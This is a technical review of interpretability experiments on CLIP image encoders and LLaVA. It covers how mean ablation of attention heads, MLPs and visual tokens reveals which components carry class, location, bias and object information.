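The researchers ablated the attention layers cumulatively, starting with the first. Accuracy hardly changed until only the last four attention layers were left intact, and then it fell steeply. The paper plots these curves without tabulating them, but a later experiment gives figures for a similar ablation in ViT-L-14. The researchers replaced all the MLP terms and every attention term before the last four layers with their means, and restricted each remaining head to 60 text-labelled directions. Accuracy was 72.77%, 2.48 points below the intact model, and some of that loss presumably comes from restricting the heads.

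Four layers are a third of ViT-B-16 but only an eighth of ViT-H-14, which has 32. So in ViT-H-14, the largest model, 28 attention layers and all 32 MLPs contribute almost nothing directly to distinguishing ImageNet classes.

The cumulative design doesn't rank the last four layers against one another. The researchers ablated the final layer only after ablating all the others, and a different order could have distributed the losses differently. If two layers write the same evidence about a dog, ablating either one alone might have little effect, and the steep drop would appear only once both were ablated.

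### The class token's attention to itself

The attention terms divide further. Each head forms a weighted sum over all source positions, including the class token itself, so for the heads $h$ in layer $l$,

$$a_0^l = \sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from the class token to position $i$, $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the linear map that the head applies to source vectors, and $N$ is the number of patches. The formula omits the layer's input normalisation, which applies to $z_i^{l-1}$. The pieces with $i = 0$ come from the class token's own earlier state.

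These pieces are easy to confuse with the input class token $z_0^0$, which is a constant. By layer 20, however, the stream at the class token's position contains information from the whole picture, and a head that attends to this position can write some of it into the sum again. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced all the $i = 0$ pieces with their means, first alone and then together with the MLPs.

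| Model | Points lost, class token's share of attention ablated | Points lost, all MLPs ablated | Points lost, both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 0.85 | 3.18 | 2.90 |
| ViT-L-14 | 0.87 | 1.13 | 1.38 |
| ViT-H-14 | 1.06 | 1.65 | 1.66 |

Ablating the class token's share and the MLPs together causes a smaller loss than the sum of their separate losses. In ViT-H-14, the loss is 1.06 points for the class token's share and 1.65 for the MLPs, but only 1.66 for both. In ViT-B-16, ablating both even causes a slightly smaller loss than ablating the MLPs alone. One possible reason is that some of what the class token copies from itself was put there by earlier MLPs, so the two groups of terms partly repeat each other.

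Nearly all the evidence that CLIP uses therefore moves from the patch positions to the class token in the last four attention layers. Gandelsman and colleagues can thus attribute an image's score for a given text to individual patches.

### The same ablations with batch means

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, ran similar ablations on four OpenCLIP models, also trained on LAION-2B. To make CLIP less dependent on backgrounds, they split the image representation into contributions from individual patches, which is simpler if everything except attention is treated as constant. They replaced the ablated values with their mean over the current batch.

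| Model | Intact accuracy (%) | Points lost, class token ablated | Points lost, MLPs ablated | Points lost, class token and MLPs ablated | Accuracy left, all attention ablated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 65.63 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 1.36 | 0.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.58 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.13 |
| ViT-L/14 | 74.01 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| ViT-H/14 | 76.40 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.03 |

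The MLP column agrees with the earlier result in direction but shows smaller losses, most clearly for ViT-B/16, where the drop is 0.85 points instead of 3.18. A batch mean includes a share of the activation it replaces, which would understate the ablation's effect. Other differences in the set-up could also contribute, since even the intact models score 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than their counterparts in the earlier experiment.

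It is less clear what the class-token column measures. Peng and colleagues describe it as the initial class token, the term $P z_0^0$. That vector is identical for every image, so replacing it with the batch mean should not change accuracy, yet accuracy drops by 0.29 to 0.67 points in the table. Normalisation could explain the drops. If the term includes $s$, its scale varies slightly from image to image, because $s$ contains each image's own $\sigma$. The column seems more likely to hold the class token's share of attention, as in the experiment by Gandelsman and colleagues, but the description doesn't fit that reading.

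The shift $b$ depends on the image, because it contains the mean and standard deviation of each image's class token. Peng and colleagues also mistakenly call it independent of the image and conclude that it can't affect cosine similarities, but even a constant vector would raise the scores of some classes more than others. These errors don't affect the decomposition, because the shares of $b$ still add up to $b$.

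The new last column shows accuracy when all attention layers are mean-ablated at once, so that only the MLP terms still differ between images. Accuracy falls to between 0.03% and 0.18%, where guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. (The batches must have mixed many classes, because the mean of a batch of dogs would have preserved "dog".) What the MLPs write directly to the class token is therefore far too weak to determine the class. It does contain some class information, since ablating the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, but this weak signal may fail to overcome the averaged attention terms, which favour the same classes for every image in the batch.

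### Why a small direct effect can mislead

Peng and colleagues conclude from these numbers that the MLPs mainly normalise and rescale features and add no new semantic content. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it measures only what an MLP writes at the class token. The image encoder in ViT-B/32 processes 49 patches and one class token. An MLP updates all 50 positions, but CLIP discards the 49 patch positions after the last layer. The direct effect therefore excludes anything the MLP writes at those positions, even if a later attention head carries it to the class token.

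The equation for the attention terms makes the omission visible. Each head reads $z_i^{l-1}$, which is itself a sum:

$$z_i^{l-1} = z_i^0 + \sum_{l'<l} a_i^{l'} + \sum_{l'<l} m_i^{l'}$$

Every late attention term therefore includes what earlier layers computed from the patches. An MLP in the middle of the network could be the only component that distinguishes a dog's ear from a cat's, and the direct-effect analysis would still attribute that distinction entirely to the head that moved the result. The same is true of the early attention layers. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledged in their first paper that they had left out such indirect effects, and they then studied one kind.

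### Neurons that act through later attention heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, start with a single neuron, one of the thousands of hidden units in an MLP. Neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has an activation $p_i^{l,n}(I)$ at position $i$, and it adds that number times a fixed vector $w^{l,n}$ to the residual stream there. A later head takes this addition along with everything else at position $i$. Putting it into the attention equation and summing over all later heads gives the neuron's second-order effect:

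$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_{h}\;\sum_{i=0}^{N} \Big(p_i^{l,n}(I)\,\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\Big)\Big(P\, W_{VO}^{l',h}\, w^{l,n}\Big)$$

The first bracket is a number that depends on the image, and the second is a vector that depends only on the trained weights. Normalisation adds scale factors and shifts, which the researchers treat as before. An MLP in the last layer has no second-order effect, since no attention layer follows it.

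This quantity lies between the direct effect, which skips the heads, and the total effect, which also includes changes in attention weights and in later MLPs. The 2024 paper calls its version of the total effect the indirect effect. It measures this effect by replacing each neuron's activation at every token with the neuron's mean for that token position, then recomputing the later layers.

The experiment used OpenAI's ViT-B-32, which has 12 layers. The researchers averaged activations over about 5,000 ImageNet training images, which kept the reference dataset separate from the validation images, and ablated all MLP neurons in a layer together. Ablating layers 8 to 10, counting from 0, caused the largest losses. The attention layers with the largest direct effects in this model are 9 to 11. One would expect this order if the MLPs prepare features on the patches and the attention layers just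 after them collect the results.

The paper reports accuracies of 29.6% after ablating layer 9's second-order effects and 52.3% after ablating its total effects. It doesn't tabulate the intact model's accuracy, but the ViT-B/32 in the table by Peng and colleagues, which has the same architecture and different training data, scored 65.63%. In that model, ablating the direct effects of all twelve MLPs lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points. Even allowing for the difference between the models, a single MLP layer matters far more than the direct effects of all of them suggest.

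Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the gap between 29.6% and 52.3% to self-repair. This is plausible because many neurons in CLIP encode the same concept. But the comparison can't separate self-repair from erasure, and if erasure explains the gap, the second-order number overstates how much the network relies on layer 9. The total effect measures how well CLIP performs without these neurons' image-specific activity, while the second-order effect better describes what the neurons pass to the heads.

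Individual neurons are very selective. The researchers repeated the ablation but left each neuron's effect intact on the images where it was strongest, and accuracy hardly changed. When they instead ablated each neuron only on the 100 images where its effect was largest, accuracy fell significantly. They conclude that a neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. This also explains why ablating one neuron at a time reveals so little. On almost all images the neuron is already close to its mean, and averaging over the whole validation set dilutes its effect on the few images where it matters.

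A neuron's second-order effect also points in roughly the same direction whenever it is large. Replacing each effect with its mean plus a multiple of one fixed direction, the first principal component, reduced accuracy negligibly. In layer 9, that component accounts for 48.2% of the variance, compared with 11.0% for total effects. The remaining variance, about half, apparently matters little for classification.

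Because the directions lie in the space shared with text, the researchers could describe each one as a combination of a few words or phrases. Many neurons combine unrelated concepts, such as yachts and a type of car, and the researchers used this in a test that doesn't rely on ablation. They took the neurons in layers 8 to 10 that matter most for telling two classes apart and collected words from them that push CLIP towards the wrong class. A language model then wrote scene descriptions containing those words, and an image generator drew the scenes. CLIP labelled 22.7 out of 100 pictures of dogs as deer, averaged over three runs. The figure was 6.3 with words derived from total effects and 0.3 with words from randomly chosen neurons. For the other four pairs of classes, the method caused only 5.3 to 8.0 errors per 100 pictures, still more than any of the alternatives. The descriptions capture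 something that influences CLIP's decisions, though usually not enough to change them.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. In a ViT-L-14 trained on LAION data and tested on a tenth of the validation set, the largest drop from ablating one layer was smaller, and the effect was spread over more layers. Ablation also takes much more compute than adding up stored direct effects. Ablating this model layer by layer took five days on one A100 GPU.

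The formula for $\phi_n^l$ uses the attention weights of the intact run. A neuron can also change those weights, because later heads compute them from the residual stream it writes to. If a neuron's main role is to make later heads attend to the dog instead of the grass, the second-order effect misses most of its influence. Gandelsman and colleagues left these effects on attention weights for future work, along with the effects of neurons on one another.

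## What single attention heads in CLIP encode

The last four attention layers of ViT-L-14 contain 64 heads, 16 in each layer. A head's direct contribution to the image representation, like a whole layer's, is a vector in the space that images share with text, so one can compare it with the vector for any sentence. Gandelsman and colleagues used such comparisons to label heads in words, then used mean ablation to test some of the labels.

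### How TextSpan labels a head

TextSpan, their labelling algorithm, starts from a head's outputs $c_1, \dots, c_K$ on $K$ images and a large pool of sentences. It looks for a small set of sentences $\mathcal{T}$ whose vectors account for as much as possible of the variance in those outputs:

$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\|\text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - \bar c)\big\|^2$$

Here $\text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the projection onto the span of the chosen sentence vectors, and $\bar c$ is the head's mean output. Because the formula subtracts $\bar c$, any part of the head's output that is the same for every image does not affect the head's label. Mean ablation keeps $\bar c$ and removes $c_k - \bar c$, so the label describes the same part of the output that the ablation removes.

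No formula gives the best set of sentences, so TextSpan chooses them one at a time. It first projects every sentence vector onto the space that the head's outputs span, which discards directions in which the head never writes. Each round then has four steps:

1. Take the inner product of every sentence vector with the head's output on every image.
2. Choose the sentence whose inner products vary most across the images.
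3. Subtract from each head output its component along the chosen sentence's vector.
4. Subtract the same component from all the sentence vectors.

Suppose a head's outputs on four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the pool contains three sentences.

| Sentence | Vector | Variance, round 1 | Vector after round 1 | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Image with a red color" | (1, 0) | 9 | (0, 0) | 0 |
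| "Image with an orange color" | (0.8, 0.6) | 6.12 | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| "An image with dogs" | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

TextSpan chooses red in round 1. Orange is a close second, but most of its variance comes from its overlap with red, so TextSpan chooses dogs in round 2. After round 1, the vectors for orange and dogs point in the same direction and would explain the same remaining variance. TextSpan chooses dogs because its vector is longer, a rule that favours sentences that overlap less with those already chosen. Adding (10, 0) to all four outputs would not change any variance in the table.

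The pool contained 3,498 sentences from ChatGPT. Gandelsman and colleagues first asked ChatGPT for general descriptions of images and later for more sentences about patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. The additions allow finer labels, but they also make a head more likely to get a colour label, since TextSpan can only choose from the pool.

### Heads for colour, counting and location

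The table shows some of the top five descriptions for four heads in ViT-L-14. L22H11 means head 11 in layer 22, counting both from 0.

| Head | Role | Some of its top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| L22H11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color"; "Sepia-toned photograph"; "Image with a red color" |
| L23H10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects"; "An image of the number 3"; "The number fifteen" |
| L21H11 | Location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert"; "Picture taken in Cyprus"; "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
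| L21H4 | Unclear | "An image with dogs"; "A photo with the letter R"; "Ancient castle walls" |

TextSpan supplies the descriptions, and a person has to summarize them. "Counting" is a reasonable summary for L23H10, although the descriptions cover two rather different kinds of picture, those of several subjects and those of numerals. No short summary fits the descriptions for L21H4.

Gandelsman and colleagues also checked the heads' labels without ablation. For a given picture, they found the images that produced the most similar output from a head. With a colour head, a picture of black-and-white objects matched other images of black-and-white objects, and with a counting head, a picture of two objects matched other images of two objects. For one location head, they mapped which image patches contributed to the text "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the map highlighted the Eiffel Tower.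 These checks support the labels of the heads they illustrate, but they do not show whether classification depends on those heads.

### How much the descriptions capture

A larger check covered all 64 heads in the last four attention layers at once. The earlier experiment, which mean-ablated everything except these layers, restricted each head to the 60 directions given by its TextSpan descriptions. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 72.77%. Mean-ablating the MLPs alone accounts for 1.13 of those 2.48 points, so restricting the heads and ablating the earlier attention layers together account for about 1.35.

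This is weaker support for the labels than it may appear. ViT-L-14 represents each position with 1,024 numbers and has 16 heads per layer, so each head passes on 64 numbers from any position. Each head's output is a vector of 768 numbers in the shared space, but apart from a small shift due to normalisation, that vector can vary in only 64 independent directions, so sixty descriptions can cover nearly all of those directions whatever the descriptions mean.

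At every size from 10 to 60 descriptions per head, the pool of ChatGPT sentences preserved more accuracy than pools of common English words or random vectors. A pool of 28,767 sentences written for the ImageNet classes reached higher accuracy than the ChatGPT pool with few descriptions per head, but this advantage had mostly disappeared at 60. Sentences about images evidently match the directions of variation in head outputs better than arbitrary vectors do. These results don't establish whether the top five sentences describe a particular head fairly, but ablation can test this on a task where the head's label can be used to predict the result.

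### Ablating the location heads on Waterbirds

The Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds of water or land, and the model has to name the type of bird. CLIP often mistakes a landbird for a waterbird when the background is water, and a waterbird for a landbird when the background is land. If the location heads supply the misleading evidence, ablating them should improve accuracy most on images where the bird and background don't match.

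Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan output to identify the heads for geographical location and type of place, then mean-ablated those heads' direct contributions. They report accuracy for each combination of bird and background, and for the worst group. For comparison, they ablated 10 random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result.

| | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
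| Waterbirds on water (%) | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbirds on land (%) | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbirds on water (%) | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbirds on land (%) | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| All images (%) | 76.7 → 83.8 | 73.1 → 84.2 | 77.0 → 84.1 |
| Worst group, best of five random trials (%) | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |

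In ViT-L-14, accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.7% to 72.9% and barely changed on the two groups with matching backgrounds, as expected from the labels. The best of five random trials also raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points, so the choice of heads may not account for all of the 25.2-point gain. Using the best random trial makes this a demanding comparison.

Ablating the location heads reduced the influence of the background in both ViT-H-14 and ViT-L-14. The accuracy gap between backgrounds, which measures how much a model depends on them, shrank in ViT-H-14 from 32.6 to 19.0 points for waterbirds and from 25.4 to 10.1 for landbirds. In ViT-L-14, it shrank from 26.9 to 14.3 for waterbirds and from 47.1 to 22.0 for landbirds. The reductions for waterbirds were roughly similar in the two models. ViT-H-14 gained only 6.1 points in its worst group, but the smaller gaps suggest that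 this is not because its location heads matter less or are mislabeled.

Unlike the two smaller models, ViT-H-14 has a general bias toward the answer "landbird". Even on water, the intact model correctly classified only 69.8% of waterbirds. Mean ablation can't correct a bias that is the same for every image, because it keeps each head's average contribution to the two class scores and leaves all other terms unchanged. In this model it made the bias stronger, since accuracy on waterbirds on water fell by 7.5 points. Worst-group accuracy reflects both this bias and dependence on the background. According to *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022), the worst group in Waterbirds is usually waterbirds on land. This is true of ViT-H-14, but in the two smaller models the worst group was landbirds on water.

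Random ablation did not help ViT-H-14. Ablating the location heads beat the best random trial by 6.3 points in ViT-H-14, 5.2 in ViT-B-16 and 15.2 in ViT-L-14, so ViT-L-14 is the exception rather than ViT-H-14. The researchers chose the location heads by judgement, and any they missed may also have limited the gains. For example, L23H5 in ViT-L-14 has "Flowing water bodies" and "A meadow" among its top descriptions. It could easily help the model tell water from land, but not everyone would call it a location head.

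Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, consider such manual labelling often inconclusive and use the model's errors to choose heads instead. They take the images whose background does not match the bird and find the heads that contribute most to the difference between the two class scores. They treat heads that stand out more on wrongly classified images than on correctly classified ones as spurious, and mean-ablate them. This requires images whose bird and background are known or predicted, but no text labels for the heads. The full method also strengthens the heads that favour the right class, so the gain they report in worst-group accuracy, over 50%, does not measure the effect of ablation alone.

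Yeo and colleagues found no difference between mean and zero ablation. With two classes, switching from one to the other only shifts the difference between the class scores by a constant, and for these heads that constant must have been too small to matter. The result is also reassuring about the earlier experiment, which the text describes as mean ablation but an appendix caption describes as zeroing the heads.

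### Heads that carry demographic bias

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to gender and age. The model was the ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-2B, and the images were 25,416 photographs of people in 42 professions from FACET, a fairness benchmark. The intact model named the profession correctly for 64.30% of the images. It recognised 37.2% of male doctors but only 13.4% of female doctors, and labelled 78.2% of the women as nurses.

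To find candidate heads, they averaged the text vectors of five phrases for each profession and each demographic group ("Woman", "Feminine face" and so on). They also averaged each head's output over all images of a profession, and computed the cosine similarity of this average with the text vector for the profession, $S_{\text{occ}}$, and for each group, $S_d$. A head became a candidate if, for at least one profession,

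$$|S_{d_1}| - |S_{d_2}| > \tau_{\text{gap}} \quad\text{and}\quad |S_{\text{occ}}| > \tau_{\text{occ}}$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the groups with the highest and second-highest absolute similarity. The first condition excludes heads that respond equally to every group. The second excludes heads that have little to do with the profession.

Unlike TextSpan, this ranking does not subtract the head's mean, which matters for ablation. If a head wrote the same vector for every photograph, and that vector was loosely associated with femininity, the head could pass both conditions, yet mean-ablating it would have no effect.

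They measured bias with Cramér's V, which compares the labels that the model gives to men and women of the same profession:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(G,K)-1)}}$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the usual statistic for association in a table, $N$ is the number of images, $G$ the number of groups and $K$ the number of predicted professions. $V$ is 0 if the labels are distributed identically in every group and 1 if the association is as strong as possible. They averaged $V$ over the professions with a statistically significant difference (19 of the 42 for gender and 7 for age). Only 55 of the 25,416 photographs show non-binary people, too few for these tests.

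They tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds. For each pair, they mean-ablated all the heads that passed, replacing each with its mean over the whole evaluation set. They kept the pair with the lowest $V$ among those that did not reduce accuracy. They therefore used the same images to compute the means, choose the thresholds and measure the final results. With 25,416 images, this reuse is hardly a problem for the means, but choosing thresholds by the outcome favours heads that happen to look good on these images.

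As a control, they ablated random heads from the same layers. For gender, the search had selected two heads in layer 21, one in layer 22 and one in layer 23, so each control run ablated random heads from those layers in the same proportions. They repeated this ten times for each attribute.

| Attribute | Heads ablated | Accuracy (%) | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | None | 64.30 | 0.381 |
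| Gender | Four selected | 64.72 | 0.362 |
| Gender | Four random | 64.16 ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |
| Age | None | 64.30 | 0.224 |
| Age | Three selected | 64.50 | 0.222 |
| Age | Three random | 63.87 ± 0.45 | 0.226 ± 0.001 |

The control is not quite fair, because the selected heads are the best result of a search, while the random sets were not chosen for their results. For gender, the selected heads still beat the random average by more than nine standard deviations, which the search alone is unlikely to explain. For age, the difference is four standard deviations, and the search could explain much of it.

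Gender bias falls by only 5% overall, but by much more for doctors, a class with 180 images of men and 179 of women.

| Heads ablated | V for doctors | Women labelled doctor (%) | Women labelled nurse (%) | Men labelled doctor (%) | Men labelled nurse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 13.4 | 78.2 | 37.2 | 39.4 |
| L23H4 | 0.237 | 26.3 | 60.9 | 38.3 | 37.8 |
| L21H2 | 0.355 | 14.0 | 74.3 | 36.7 | 39.4 |
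| L21H10 | 0.356 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 37.8 | 38.9 |
| L22H14 | 0.402 | 13.4 | 78.8 | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| All four | 0.212 | 29.6 | 55.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |

L23H4 clearly has the largest effect. Yasser and colleagues credit it with 87% of the reduction, but the changes from ablating the four heads separately add up to 0.246, more than the 0.187 from ablating them together, so such percentages are not true shares of the total. L23H4 also has the largest effect for craftsmen. Ablating all four heads raised accuracy for female craftsmen from 31.6% to 41.1% and lowered it for male craftsmen from 41.5% to 38.6%.

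Among the 19 professions with significant gender bias, accuracy rose in 11, fell in 7 and stayed the same in one. Accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points. The intact model had relied partly on gender to recognise many female nurses, and without that signal it labelled more nurses as doctors. Yasser and colleagues therefore present mean ablation as a diagnostic tool and advise against treating it as a way to remove bias. After ablation, every image still receives the head's average output over the dataset, including any gender signal in that average.

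The results for age are all weak. The intact model recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones. Ablating the three age heads left accuracy for older guards unchanged and raised $V$ for guards from 0.238 to 0.247. There were only 29 older guards, so each photograph changes accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, and this class is too small to show much either way. Yasser and colleagues suggest that age bias is spread over more heads than gender bias. They acknowledge that their ranking may instead be worse at finding age heads, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. One of the three age heads, L23H4, is also the main gender head, and ablating all three reduced gender bias by 0.015, far more than it reduced age bias.

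### Removing heads to improve retrieval

The bias experiments target heads that cause a known type of error. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched the whole image encoder for heads whose removal improves retrieval, the task of finding the right image for a caption or the right caption for an image. In the procedure they call ablation, they multiply a head's attention weights on the image patches by 0.1 and then rescale each row of weights to sum to 1, so the class token receives the weight that the patches lose. This procedure does not insert a mean, a zero or any other fixed vector.

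Suppose that a head gives weight $a$ to the class token, whose mapped vector is $v_0$, and that $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the mapped patch vectors. The head's output changes as follows:

$$a\,v_0 + (1-a)\,\bar v \;\longrightarrow\; a'\,v_0 + (1-a')\,\bar v, \qquad a' = \frac{a}{a + 0.1\,(1-a)}$$

If $a$ is 0.5, $a'$ is 0.91 and the patches contribute little. If $a$ is 0.02, $a'$ is only 0.17, and most of the output still comes from the patches. In later layers, the class token also contains information about the image, so the altered output still varies with the input. All later layers run again on this altered output, so the measured change is a total effect. The experiment differs in both respects from mean ablation of direct contributions.

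Lin and colleagues first altered one head at a time in a Chinese version of CLIP with 144 heads. They measured mean recall, which is the percentage of searches that return the right match in the top 1, 5 or 10 results, averaged over those three cutoffs. Depending on the head altered, mean recall on a validation set ranged from about 3.7 points below the intact model's 79.9% to 1.2 points above it. When they altered all the heads that had individually raised recall when altered, recall rose by 2.6 points on the validation set but by only 1.5 on separate test images. The test gain may be smaller because, among 144 heads, some will look harmful on the validation set by chance.

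The main experiments used either a genetic algorithm to search for good combinations of heads or gradient descent to learn a separate attention factor for each head. Both methods used 1,000 image-caption pairs. The table shows the better of the two results for English CLIP on the test images of MS COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs.

| Model | Finding images from captions, mean recall (%) | Finding captions from images, mean recall (%) |
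|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 58.9 → 61.5 | 76.0 → 77.4 |
| ViT-L | 63.7 → 66.2 | 77.0 → 79.1 |
| ViT-H | 66.8 → 68.7 | 78.7 → 80.4 |

The paper's headline gain of 11.1 points comes from the largest Chinese model, on a test that included all the images in a Chinese dataset. For English CLIP, the gains are modest but consistent, and they required removing 31% to 40% of all heads with the genetic algorithm. After a new search that included 500 ImageNet training images, ImageNet accuracy also rose by 1.1 to 1.5 points.

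Removing a third of CLIP's heads helps with some images and hurts with others. In ViT-B, the share of searches that ranked the right image first rose from 74.8% to 77.4% on photographs from another benchmark, but fell from 17.1% to 14.6% on pictures of program code, calculations and Chinese text. Some of the removed heads presumably help with images that the 1,000 pairs did not include. Lin and colleagues also varied the factor of 0.1 in the Chinese ViT-B. Recall peaked at 0.1 and declined when they suppressed the patches further, so even heads that do harm at full strength seem to contribute something useful.

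### When the label and the ablation disagree

A head's label may not match its direct effect, because the effect depends on how much the head's output varies along the difference between the classes' text vectors. TextSpan describes only the directions in which the output varies, not how large that variation is compared with other heads' or whether it separates the classes in a given task. A head's output can vary almost purely with colour and still have little effect, because the output is small or because colour doesn't distinguish the classes. Even a large direct effect doesn't change the prediction if other heads supply enough of the same evidence.

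A head can distinguish women from men along a direction that has little to do with the difference between "doctor" and "nurse". L21H2 is an example. Its top two descriptions in the original TextSpan labelling are "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man", a clear gender label, yet ablating it reduced $V$ for doctors by 0.044, roughly a quarter of the reduction from ablating L23H4.

In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) compared the labels of attention heads with the heads' effects in six CLIP models. They had ChatGPT summarise each head's top five descriptions as one concept, and had three language models judge whether each description fitted that concept. A head's score is the number of descriptions, from 0 to 5, that all three models accepted. In one run they zeroed the attention weights of all heads that scored 5, and in a separate run those of all heads that scored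 0 or 1.

In OpenAI's ViT-L-14, 16 of the 64 heads in the last four layers scored 5, and nine of those had the label "Locations". Removing all 16 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of ten everyday classes such as ships and horses, from 86.94% to 86.29%. Removing the same heads lowered accuracy from 31.91% to 23.21% on a test of naming the country where a photograph was taken.

The heads with clean labels usually mattered more. Madasu and colleagues checked this against random sets of the same size, and the difference was smaller in the larger models. The clearest exception is the ViT-B-16 trained on LAION data, where removing the 13 heads with a score of 5 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 82.82% to 78.91%, but removing six heads with a score of 0 or 1 lowered it to 75.38%.

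Gandelsman and colleagues give three reasons why a head may lack a clear role: it may not correspond to any coherent property, the pool may lack sentences that describe it, or it may have a coherent role only together with other heads. In all three cases, the head's output can still separate classes. For example, the mixture of dogs, castles and letters in L21H4 would be useful for recognising a dog.

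The six heads may still matter less than they appear to. Setting attention weights to zero removes a head's average output as well as its variation, and the average adds a different constant to each class score. Losing those constants can shift predictions towards certain classes even if the heads provide no information about the individual image. Mean ablation of the same six heads would keep the constants and show how much of the 7.4-point loss comes from losing information about the image.

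## Replacing the visual tokens of a generative model

Ablating a head's direct effect in CLIP takes one subtraction, but ablating the visual tokens of a generative VLM requires replacing the tokens, running the whole language model again and checking its output. Neo and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5 to find out which of its 576 visual tokens carry the information about a particular object.

The architecture doesn't guarantee that information about an object stays in the tokens for the patches showing it. CLIP's encoder lets every patch attend to every other patch through more than twenty layers, so information about a dog could end up anywhere in the grid. Darcet and colleagues had found that vision transformers, including a version of CLIP, turn a few background patches into unusually long vectors that seem to store features of the whole image. A language model could in principle rely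 mainly on those vectors.

### The experiment on LLaVA-1.5

Neo and colleagues averaged the adapter's output over all positions of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, then replaced each token in a chosen set of visual tokens with this mean. They used a mean to keep the replacement near the usual norm and distribution of visual tokens. The visual sequence still has 576 tokens in the same order, and the prompt text does not change.

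The test images came from the training set of COCO, a dataset of photographs with labeled objects. Neo and colleagues selected images with fewer than four labeled objects, including a small one (1,000 to 2,000 square pixels, which they put at 2–4% of the image) that was the only one of its kind in the image. They then covered that object with noise and kept the image only if LLaVA identified the object in the original but not in the noisy version. This left 4,318 images.

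They selected the tokens to replace in five ways:

- the tokens for the patches that contain the object
- the object tokens plus their neighbours, up to one or two positions away
- register tokens, meaning those whose length is more than two standard deviations from the mean length
- random tokens
- the tokens with the highest scores under Integrated Gradients, a method that moves the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to its real value and adds up the gradient of the "Yes" score along the way

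After each replacement, they ran three tests. In the first, they asked the model to describe the image and checked whether the object's name appeared word for word. In the second, they asked whether the object was in the image and checked whether "Yes" had turned into "No". For the third, they wrote questions by hand for 100 images, such as "What is on the bed?", started the model's answer with "It is a" and looked at the next word. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong. The average token counts are for the first two tests.

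| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description (%) | Yes/no question (%) | Open question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.33 | 15.38 | 33.33 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.79 | 51.28 | 86.67 |
| Object and tokens up to two away | 60 | 76.92 | 64.10 | 92.22 |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5.13 | 0.00 | 3.33 |
| Random | 40 | 2.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 100 | 7.32 | 0.00 | 4.44 |
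| Random | 250 | 24.39 | 0.00 | 16.67 |

(The caption in the paper has the scale backwards: it describes lower percentages as a greater impact.)

Replacing 33 tokens at the object's location did far more damage than replacing 250 random tokens, or 43% of the image. In most images, the 250 must include several of the object's own tokens, yet the model still answered every yes/no question correctly, so seeing part of an object is apparently enough. Replacing tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients also did less damage than replacing a comparable number of object tokens.

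The percentages suggest a much smaller sample than 4,318 images. Every figure for object and register tokens in the first two tests is a multiple of 1/39 (71.79% is 28/39, 51.28% is 20/39, and 5.13% is 2/39). The figures for random tokens fit a sample of 41 images, and those for the open questions fit 90. With 39 images, the standard error on 71.79% is about 7 percentage points. The contrast with random tokens is much larger than that, but there are too few failures to compare register tokens (two failures) with 40 random tokens (one failure).

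The statistics are better for a second model, LLaVA-Phi, which uses Phi-3 as its language model. Replacing the object and adjacent tokens caused failures in 82.89% of descriptions, 86.48% of yes/no answers and 96.23% of open questions. The yes/no figures are consistent with a sample of 488.

### Why the neighbouring tokens matter

LLaVA-1.5 still mentioned the object in two thirds of its descriptions when only the object's own tokens were replaced. Also replacing the ring of adjacent tokens raised the number of images where the model failed to mention the object from 13 to 28. The number of tokens can't explain this increase, since replacing 40 random tokens had almost no effect.

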